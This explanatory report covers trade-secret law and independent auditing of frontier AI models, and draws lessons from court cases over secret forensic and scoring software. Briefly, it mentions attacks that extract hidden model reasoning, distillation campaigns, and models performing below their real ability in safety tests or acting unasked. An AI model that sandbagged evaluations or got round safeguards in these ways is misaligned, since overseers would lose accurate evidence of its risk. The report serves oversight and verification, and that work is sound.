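# Trade secrets and independent verification of frontier AI models

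## What AI companies keep secret and what outsiders want to check

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains and controls it, usually lets the public use the model through a website or an app but keeps most of the rest secret, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers also keep secret their training data, their training methods and much of the evidence they use to decide that a model is safe to release.

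Customers, insurers, regulators and courts depend on that evidence, so they have reason to want someone outside the company to check its claims about its models. Developers reply that they cannot publish everything, because rivals and attackers would read it too. How far outsiders can check a developer's claims while the secrets stay secret depends on what the law protects, what the developer is withholding and why, and which claim they want to test.

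### What the law counts as a trade secret

Under the federal definition in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be financial, scientific, technical or business information in almost any form, including code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave the second condition its present wording, which replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information. A training technique that every rival laboratory already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody else knows about it.

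The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, has a very similar test. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information neither generally know it nor have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if the person in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

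Trade secrets are not registered. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains in its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* that no office examines a claim in advance and the law does not presume that it is valid. The holder has to prove it if a dispute reaches court. When a developer marks a document "trade secret", it is therefore making a claim that in most cases no judge has tested. Many such claims would probably succeed, since the category is broad. It includes what lawyers call negative information, such as a drug company's failed attempts to control a side effect, because a competitor who learns of the failure can skip the same experiment. A developer's record of a safeguard that did not work could qualify for the same reason, and a safety evaluator would want to see that record.

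Trade secret law forbids wrongful ways of obtaining information and passing it on, but it gives no monopoly over the information itself. Both the American and the European texts allow a rival to discover the same method independently. Both also permit reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, although the European directive lets a contract rule this out. The law also does not cover the general skill that people carry from job to job. The comment to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, excludes an employee's personal skills and talents.

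The most useful rule for outside checking is that a company can disclose a trade secret in confidence without losing its protection. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a summary of US case law, states that secrecy need not be absolute and applies this rule to confidential disclosures to employees, licensees or others. WIPO says the same about information that a company shares with a partner under a confidentiality agreement. The European directive also mentions audits that the law requires. It allows the auditor to acquire a secret lawfully and leaves the auditor's duty of confidentiality in force. Courts can impose a comparable duty through a protective order, which lets one side in a case inspect confidential material on condition that it does not disclose it to others.

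A developer that shows its training records to an evaluator bound to confidentiality keeps its trade secret, but it risks the evaluator breaking that promise or having the records stolen. If the information then becomes generally known in the field, it loses its protection, and suing the person who leaked it does not make it secret again. Still, the risk of losing a trade secret is a weaker objection to confidential inspection than to publication.

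### What developers hold back

The best measure of this secrecy is an annual index that scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) were among the most opaque topics. Some of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies in the 2025 index, but some of it clearly reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

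Companies can release a model's weights without explaining how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let the public download their flagship models, yet they averaged only 30 on the index. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose extensively and still run a business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, so its score is poor evidence of how much the same openness would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which were in a middle group averaging 36.

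AI companies have also begun to hide their models' reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers increasingly show users only a summary of these steps or nothing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this "protected reasoning" as the model's internal record for working through a task. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that people who run AI agents pay for this text and need it to trace what an agent did. O’Shei concedes that the text is not always a reliable guide, but says it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

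Developers also have models that they do not release to the public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer might use its most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. Testing the public product would reveal little about either. Outsiders also lack access to internal records of incidents, such as a safeguard failing or an agent doing something nobody had asked for. Near-misses often give early warning of later failures, a lesson Brundage and colleagues draw from safety-critical industries such as aviation, where incident reporting is mandatory. An outsider who sees only a finished safety report cannot tell how many near-misses came before it.

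### Why they hold it back

One reason for secrecy is that rivals could copy the work. Even without the weights, they can do this by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reasoning text seems especially valuable for distillation. According to O'Shei's summary of an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on a stronger model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries of it. Both companies have an obvious interest in these conclusions, but the experiment tests the right comparison, and it gives developers a reason to hide the full reasoning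 even when they are willing to show a summary.

Developers also worry that a detailed description of a safeguard can help attackers get round it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for this reason. Sometimes the commercial and safety arguments apply to the same item. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact reasoning as a matter of cyber safety as well as competition. The student-model experiment directly supports the commercial argument, but it supports the safety argument only if the copied skills would reach people who would misuse them or would arrive without the original model's safeguards.

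AI companies also hold other people's private data. Chatbot logs can include medical, legal and family matters, and training data can contain personal information that the people it describes never meant to give an AI company. The developer may have no right to disclose this data. Privacy can also be a reason for disclosure, since the European Union's trade secrets directive preserves people's right to access their personal data when a trade secret holder is processing it.

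These reasons for secrecy call for different precautions. If a company fears copying, it matters whether the evaluator has ties to a competitor. If it fears misuse, even an independent evaluator needs good computer security, since a thief could take the material from the evaluator's machines. The company can often remove personal data from a file before anyone outside reads it, but removing names from a log doesn't hide a valuable training method.

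A fourth motive for secrecy is to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders cannot tell a refusal made for this reason from one made for the others. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes no company admitting to this motive. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told the agency that information laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk, and that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

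### Publishing a fact and verifying it

Publishing a fact makes it available to everybody, whereas verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Their example is a training compute figure. When a company publishes such a figure, normally nobody has verified it. A company can also keep the figure confidential but let two or three people confirm it from the hardware records, so that the public learns only that the claim holds.

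Financial auditing has long worked in this second way. Accountants read contracts and ledgers that competitors never see, and investors get the auditor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, partly because many safety details are legitimately confidential and partly because most readers could not interpret raw disclosures. Anthropic makes a similar argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. It offers instead to show the material to outside evaluators, who then report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

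The weakness of this arrangement is that the public must trust the checker instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed badly, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A confidential finding is also of little use to the public if the company can stop the evaluator from reporting it, which is why evaluators and developers now disagree over the right to publish.

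### Four kinds of claim

Outsiders want to check claims about how a model behaves (behaviour), whether the tested model is the one people use (identity), how the developer trained and guarded the model (process), and whether the developer's safety conclusion follows from its evidence (conclusion).

One example of a behaviour claim comes from OpenAI, which, according to O'Shei, reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 0.2% of the time in an internal test. Anyone with an account could gather evidence about this claim by trying some attacks and counting the successes. Their success rate might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI chose its own set of attacks, and even if every attack they tried failed, a successful one could still exist.

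The same test gave a success rate of 54.0% on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A reader who mistook a report on one of these models for a report on the other would be badly misled, so a model's identity needs its own check. The different names make this change visible, but a developer can also change the weights, filters or surrounding software without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies frequently update systems without giving outside assessors access to re-examine them. Someone who sends text to a remote server and gets text back has no direct way to tell which weights produced it.

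One question about process is whether a model's training data included the questions on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). If it did, the model's score will overstate its ability. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results. Asking the model more questions can raise a suspicion of overlap, but the direct evidence is in the training records. Checking claims about how a company guards its model, such as who inside the company can copy the weights, depends even more on records and staff interviews.

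A conclusion claim can be wrong even if every fact supporting it is correct. The tests may have been too easy, or the model may have performed below its real ability. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed it. Such a review requires judging an argument, which takes expertise as well as access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, based on how much an audit takes on trust, and count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest level. That rating is not disinterested, because three of the paper's listed authors work at METR.

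### How much of a model an evaluator can see

People in the field classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, which can show that a model came close to answering a question it refused. White-box access opens all the internals, including the weights and the calculations the model performs to produce an answer, so the evaluator can look for the causes of a behaviour or alter the model and see what changes.

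An evaluator can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model's weights. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and permits chosen tests through an interface it controls. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. A few collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access, such as to a model's reasoning text or to internal documents.

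The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe degrees of access to a model and don't cover company documents such as training logs, incident records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. A developer could give an evaluator access to all of a model's weights and still withhold those documents. The evaluator would be well placed to study the model's behaviour, but would still have to ask the company for its files to check most process claims or the reasoning behind a safety conclusion.

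## Criminal court rulings on secret software

A court can order a company to hand over internal files that an outside evaluator can only request. US criminal courts have repeatedly had to decide whether to do so, because police and prosecutors use privately owned software to match DNA, identify faces and predict who will reoffend. When defendants ask how the software reached its result, vendors often reply that this is a trade secret. The programs in these cases are much simpler than a frontier model, but the cases show how judges respond when a company refuses to let someone with a strong need inspect its software. In a few cases, experts were able to read the code.

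### Loomis and Chubbs: access refused

In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after reading a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Chan's *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* describes the scores as three bar charts on a scale of one to ten. They put Loomis at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), and the judge gave them as one reason for ruling out probation. Loomis suspected that COMPAS took his gender into account, but he could not check because the developer would not disclose how the program calculated its scores.

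Loomis argued that this secrecy violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered, in part, whether the proprietary nature of COMPAS kept defendants from challenging its scientific validity. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices ruled against him. They reasoned that he could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record the program used to produce them. This only partly answers his objection, because a defendant who confirms that the program has the right number of past arrests still doesn't know whether it gives arrests too much weight.

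The court required warnings about the software instead of access to it. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* lists several: officials must tell the sentencing judge that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as higher risk. Judges also may not use the score to make a sentence longer or shorter. A Wisconsin judge therefore learns that COMPAS may be unreliable, but neither the judge nor the defendant is given a way to check.

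The other leading refusal, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), concerned TrueAllele, a program that the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics uses to interpret DNA samples too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed to the sample ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

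A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the defendant contributed DNA to the sample than if the defendant did not. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are a million to one. To calculate the ratio, the program needs a statistical model of how DNA samples go wrong, such as when a fragment from a real contributor is not detected or a stray fragment contaminates the sample.

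California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977 after TrueAllele gave an extremely large ratio for a sample from the victim's body. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the trial judge ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its source code, the human-readable text of the program, under protective measures. The Court of Appeal reversed that order, applying a test from an earlier civil case involving the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone. Under this test, once a company shows that it has a trade secret, the party seeking access must show specifically that the information is relevant and necessary. The company does not have to explain why a protective order would be inadequate until that party has done so.

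Chubbs's experts said that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to evaluate TrueAllele. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, replied that the company had already disclosed its method, mathematical model, validation studies and manuals. The judges agreed with Perlin and said the defence had not explained how the code would help its challenge. They added that the constitutional right to confront witnesses does not entitle a defendant to privileged trade secrets before trial.

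### Pickett, Ellis and Arteaga: access granted

Six years later, the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result about the same program in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). According to the opinion, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett a few blocks away and found a revolver and a ski mask along his path. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask but could not handle the samples from the guns. The State sent those data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver.

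No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a Frye hearing, at which the State must show that experts in the relevant field generally accept a new scientific method. Perlin testified for two days, and before cross-examination the defence asked for the source code, the outside libraries it depends on and the records of its development. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court reversed. It held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" may inspect, under a protective order, the code and records of its testing, design, bug reports and changes. To decide whether the need exists, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including what experts say in support of it), how specific it is, how well the court can safeguard the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

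The California and New Jersey courts both require the defendant to make a specific showing of need, but they reached different results because they differed over what was enough. In *Pickett* the defence relied on Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed two comparable programs. Adams explained that such a program has dozens or hundreds of parameters that affect its behaviour, and that defects in the code can produce misleading results. The judges also distinguished the validity of the published method from the correctness of the code that carries it out, which the California court had treated together. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president had recommended that independent experts check both, but nobody had done this for TrueAllele's code.

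The New Jersey judges also examined why so many earlier courts had refused to order disclosure of the code. Many had relied on *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that TrueAllele's reliability could be assessed without it. Criminal Legal News reports that the judges found this reasoning unsound and called the rulings built on it a "house of cards". If later judges mostly repeated the first decision, the long list of rulings against disclosure is weaker evidence than it looks.

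Within weeks, a federal judge in western Pennsylvania followed *Pickett* in *United States v. Ellis* (2021). The defence had subpoenaed TrueAllele's source code, and the government objected that the code was a trade secret and that the defence did not need it. The judge found that the DNA evidence was central to the case, considered the Supreme Court's general test for criminal subpoenas, and upheld the subpoena under a protective order. *Ellis* extended the reasoning to a federal prosecution, but a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

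*State v. Arteaga* (2023) applied similar reasoning to face recognition. New Jersey police investigating an armed robbery sent an image to New York for a search, which returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Arteaga's lawyer asked for the software's name, manufacturer, algorithms, source code and error rates, and for the qualifications of the analyst who ran the search. According to the digital rights group EFF, an appeals court called the technology novel and untested and ordered prosecutors to turn over detailed information, including the source code and error rate. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* reports that the ruling also covered the software's performance in tests by NIST, the US standards agency.

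Winning access may come too late to help the defendant who asked for it. Arteaga told police that he had been visiting relatives in New York State and that an aunt's friend had seen him there, but the friend died before confirming this. A judge ordered Arteaga held in jail until trial. A 2024 Route Fifty headline called the ruling "a hollow victory in fight to bring transparency."

New Jersey's courts have continued to consider how far the right extends. An informant knew a suspect only as "Fat Daddy", and police ran images from a social media account through a face recognition system, which matched them to Tybear Miles's mugshot. According to the opinion in *State v. Tybear Miles*, the *Pickett* test has an earlier step, in which the State must show good cause to keep the information secret before the defendant must show a need for it. An appeals court upheld Miles's right to the information,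 and in 2025 the State took the dispute to the New Jersey Supreme Court. The *Respondent's Supplemental Brief* asked that court to adopt the *Arteaga* ruling for the whole state. The case tests that ruling's limits because three other people identified Miles in a separate video, so the prosecution does not depend on the software alone.

### How a protective order works

To be useful, a protective order has to state who may see the code, where and on what equipment, what notes or copies they may take, and what happens if they break the rules. The *Pickett* judges said that such an order needs "teeth", and the penalties they mentioned include suspension of a professional licence, disciplinary action and prosecution for criminal contempt of court.

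Restrictive terms can defeat the purpose of a code inspection. Before the *Pickett* appeal, Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence look at the code, but the reviewer could take only handwritten notes and could not run the program (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2020). Pickett's lawyers wanted an order that bound their expert to secrecy but still allowed an effective review. Running the code is important because a reviewer who finds a suspicious passage needs to run the program on a test sample, change that passage and see whether the result changes.

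Cybergenetics had a reason for its limits, since an expert who takes home a digital copy can lose it. A computer with no internet connection, in an office that neither side controls, would largely address both sides' concerns. The expert could run tests there but not take the code away. In *Ellis*, the judge told the two sides to agree on the place and manner of inspection and submit a joint draft.

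A protective order also leaves the public no better informed. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that filed a brief in the *Miles* appeal with two other organisations, cites Supreme Court decisions on the public's right of access to criminal trials. If an expert finds a serious fault under a strict order, other people convicted with the help of the same program may never hear about it.

### What experts found in the code

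The best-documented review concerned the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner developed to interpret difficult DNA samples. For years the office refused to show defence experts the code, even under a protective order. A federal judge allowed a review in 2016, and Nathaniel Adams examined the code. *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), by Jeanna Matthews, Adams and colleagues, reports that the code contained an undisclosed function that in some circumstances left part of the DNA data out of the calculation.

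The omission matters because programs like FST calculate a likelihood ratio at each of several places in the DNA and multiply the ratios together. Suppose three places give ratios of 10, 10 and 0.1, for a combined ratio of 10. If the program drops the third place, which favours the defendant, the combined ratio becomes 100 and the evidence looks ten times stronger than it is.

Matthews and colleagues then measured how often this happened in samples from the medical examiner's validation study. The function left out data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%, and it shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Some of the researchers had worked for defendants, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check their result because the judge unsealed the code in 2017.

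The *Pickett* judges went somewhat too far in describing FST as unreliable and saying that the review forced its elimination. The medical examiner defended the tool and had already replaced it for new cases at the start of 2017, before the code became public. The review did clearly establish that FST, which the city had used in more than 1,300 cases, did something its published description did not mention.

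In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer of the Alcotest breathalyser to release its code for independent review. The reviewers found significant errors, but the court still accepted the machine's results, subject to conditions. The *Pickett* judges also wrote that analysts found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, after a court forced STRmix's owner to reveal the code in 2015. Thirteen days after the *Pickett* ruling, STRmix (2021) published a statement that some of what outside groups had told the court about its software was incorrect. The STRmix episode is therefore weaker evidence than FST, where the researchers published a measurement.

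Nobody appears to have documented a leak from any of these reviews. FST's code did become public, but only because a judge decided to release it. Only a handful of experts have seen such code, and a company may not notice when someone copies it, so the record can rule out frequent, obvious leaks but not rare or hidden ones.

### Wexler's case against the privilege, and the vendors' reply

The law professor Rebecca Wexler gave the fullest argument for disclosure in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argues against the trade secret privilege, the rule that the California court applied in *Chubbs*, which can let a company withhold relevant evidence altogether. She calls the privilege harmful, ahistorical and unnecessary in criminal cases.

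1. Trade secret law exists to stop people from unfairly taking a business's valuable information. A defendant wants the information in order to test the evidence, and is not a competitor.
2. When a secret does need protection, a judge can issue a protective order. Civil courts use these orders even between direct competitors, who have far more to gain from misusing what they see.
3. A privilege adds a further hurdle, because the defendant must show that the secret is necessary before seeing it. Someone who has never seen the code will often be unable to say what is wrong with it.
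4. The privilege therefore keeps out some evidence that would have helped the defence, while giving the company little protection that a protective order would not.
5. Courts should accordingly refuse to recognise the privilege in criminal cases and rely on protective orders.

Under Wexler's proposal, the ordinary rules on relevance and burdensome requests would still limit what defendants could get. Her third premise is hard to deny after FST, since no defendant could have named the undisclosed function before an expert read the code. It also counts against a demanding version of the *Pickett* test, because a judge who required evidence of a particular bug would deny most requests. The New Jersey judges avoided this problem by accepting a general explanation of why code matters.

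Vendors reply that validation studies already answer the question. In these studies, a laboratory prepares DNA mixtures from known people and checks whether the program gives high ratios to contributors and low ratios to non-contributors. This directly tests what a court cares about and would reveal many bugs. But although a study can show that true contributors usually score higher, no laboratory can measure the "correct" ratio for a given sample, so a program could report inflated ratios without obviously failing. A study also covers only the version and the kinds of sample that the laboratory tested. In *Pickett*, the defence also objected that Perlin had taken part in the validation studies it was being asked to accept.

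A second reply is that the defence would learn very little from reading the code. Perlin said that a few dozen lines of its dense mathematics could take hours to decipher. He estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish, a figure that CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett* repeats. That implies about 170,000 lines, at 2,000 working hours a year. But reviewers compare the design documents with the parts of the code that should carry them out, look through past bug reports and test anything that seems wrong, rather than reading every line. The FST reviewer found the hidden function without spending years on it.

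The vendors' best argument is that repeated disclosure increases the risk of a leak. A company in a civil lawsuit may have to show its code to one opponent, whereas a DNA software company could have to show it to a new defence expert in every prosecution. If each disclosure had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% after ten disclosures and 63% after a hundred. Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be far lower, but the comparison with civil cases in Wexler's second premise does not account for this cumulative risk.

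Repetition justifies inspecting the code in fewer places, though, not refusing inspection. Courts could require every defence expert to use the same secure room, or treat one thorough independent review of each software version as the starting point for later cases. But a single review would require a defendant to trust an examiner whom someone else chose. The *Pickett* judges wanted the defence to have its own access, because in an adversarial trial each side tests the other's evidence.

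### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Judges can also put pressure on vendors by keeping poorly explained results out of the trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on reliable methods. The rule covers experts who rely on AI, but it is unclear what happens when a party presents the AI's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works.

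The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule's 2026 version applies the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that would count as such testimony if a person gave it. The party offering the output would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

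An explanatory note to the draft says that when nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find that the party relying on it has not proved the method reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show few errors. The note also tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether they and the opposing side have access to it. The rule would not force a developer to disclose anything, but refusing all outside testing would make its product harder to use in court.

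The proposal has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and that the comment period ended in February 2026. Some commenters thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that unexplained AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

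The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask whether the country needs the rule, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* explains. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving towards shelving the project, partly because of disagreement over how to define AI.

### From source code to learned models

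The FST reviewer could find the fault by reading the code because a programmer had written it as an instruction. The source code of a large AI model, however, mostly describes how to combine an input with the model's weights, which largely determine its behaviour. The same code can run a model that refuses to help make a weapon and a copy retrained to agree, and an expert who read every line would not know which of the two it was running. An order that, like Cybergenetics' offer, let experts read the code but not run anything would be almost worthless for such a model.

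Code review would still help with the ordinary software around the model. Programmers write the filters that block dangerous requests, the system that routes users to models, and the scripts that score safety tests. A mistake in a scoring script could make a model look safer than it is, and a reviewer could find it much as one found the hidden function in FST.

Some of the other material in these cases applies better to frontier models. The *Pickett* order included test records, bug reports and change logs. For a frontier model, these would cover failed safety tests and changes made after the evaluation. Face recognition software usually relies on learned models too, and much of what Arteaga requested concerned the software's measured performance. An evaluator of a large model would want the developer's own figures and permission to run new tests. Experiments on auditor access can show how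 much an evaluator gains from also having the weights and other internals.

Chan proposes letting companies keep the algorithm secret but denying trade secret protection to training data, performance statistics and descriptions of the method. This division suits learned models in one respect, because those materials reveal more about a learned model than its code does. However, AI developers would fiercely resist the proposal because, unlike a protective order, it would also remove the legal protection of training data against rivals.

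Courts that granted access to secret software relied on the defendant's right to a fair trial. A customer, researcher or regulator who wants to inspect a frontier model cannot invoke that right, and needs a civil claim, a statute or the developer's consent.

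## Civil and data-protection rulings on secret algorithms

Some people who lost a job, a state benefit or a phone contract because of a secret algorithm have won cases outside the criminal courts. Judges have ruled against a public body's use of a system that nobody could check, required a company to show its secret to a neutral authority, or let the opposing side's experts inspect the material under tight controls.

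### Houston and SyRI: stopping the use

Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district defined effectiveness by these scores and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

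SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them. Nine teachers and their union sued. Their expert had far more access to the code than any teacher could get, and still could not reproduce the scores. The code alone would not have been enough to check a score, because an error in one teacher's records could change every other teacher's score. The district gave this as a reason for refusing to correct individual scores, since it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis.

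Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 appeals case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked and had cross-examined its director, but their samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that they should have had the chance to run their own tests. Smith reasoned that teachers also needed a way to test the result, not just a description of the method.

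The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted this, but held that the district still could not violate its employees' rights. When a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, he held, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district also argued, much as the Wisconsin court had in *Loomis*, that the score was only one factor. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the number the district used to decide who was ineffective.

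The ruling did not establish that the scores were wrong. Smith was deciding which claims could go to trial, and he allowed only the one about fair procedure. He rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, partly because one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that they correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The two sides then settled. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss teachers over "unverifiable" scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Federal Suit Settlement*, by the teachers' union AFT, describes the ban as lasting as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, so a vendor that allowed such tests could presumably return.

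The Dutch government went further than SAS and kept its risk model secret even from the judges. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), SyRI could combine 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and benefit records, to identify people for fraud investigation. The government refused to disclose the model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. This reason is closer to an AI developer's fear of helping attackers than to SAS's fear of competitors.

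The government told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree that gave points for each warning sign and marked anyone whose total reached a cut-off as a potential hit. It also said that inspectors had validated the model. Because the system was secret, the judges could check none of this. Relying on ministers' statements to parliament, they assumed that SyRI was not using deep learning, although the law would have permitted it.

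The Dutch court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody could tell without seeing the model whether it treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The court held that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but it dismissed the claimants' request for the risk models. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, says that the government did not appeal.

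The Dutch judges objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" of other legal safeguards to compensate, and they criticised the absence of an independent review before each project. They did not rule out secret models altogether, and a government that let a trusted outsider examine the model in confidence would have had a better case.

Both decisions also depended on the user being a public body. The constitutional right at issue in Houston protects only against government action, so a private school using the same scores would not have faced the same claim. Neither decision restricted the algorithm's other users. If a court stopped a school district from rating teachers with a frontier model, the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

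### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: showing the secret to a neutral body

European data protection law also applies to private companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained what a company must provide and what happens when it claims that the information is a trade secret.

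A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated process to rate her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the company gave her a score that indicated very good credit and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

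A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers. The Vienna judges asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR required.

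The EU court answered that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

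The EU court suggested that a company could explain a result by saying how far a change in the personal data would have changed it. Suppose a company calculates a score as 300 + 40 × (address factor) + 25 × (age factor) and requires 500 points for a contract. A customer who receives only this formula doesn't know what factors the company assigned to her address and age, or which of them led the company to reject her. She would learn more if the company told her that the same application from a different address would have succeeded. The court added that a complicated system does not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

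A clear explanation can still be false, and CK had good reason to suspect this one because she had been refused despite a very good score. The EU court held that if the actual assessment was worse than the one Dun & Bradstreet gave her, the company must explain the difference. But a customer cannot rerun the calculation to check the company's explanation.

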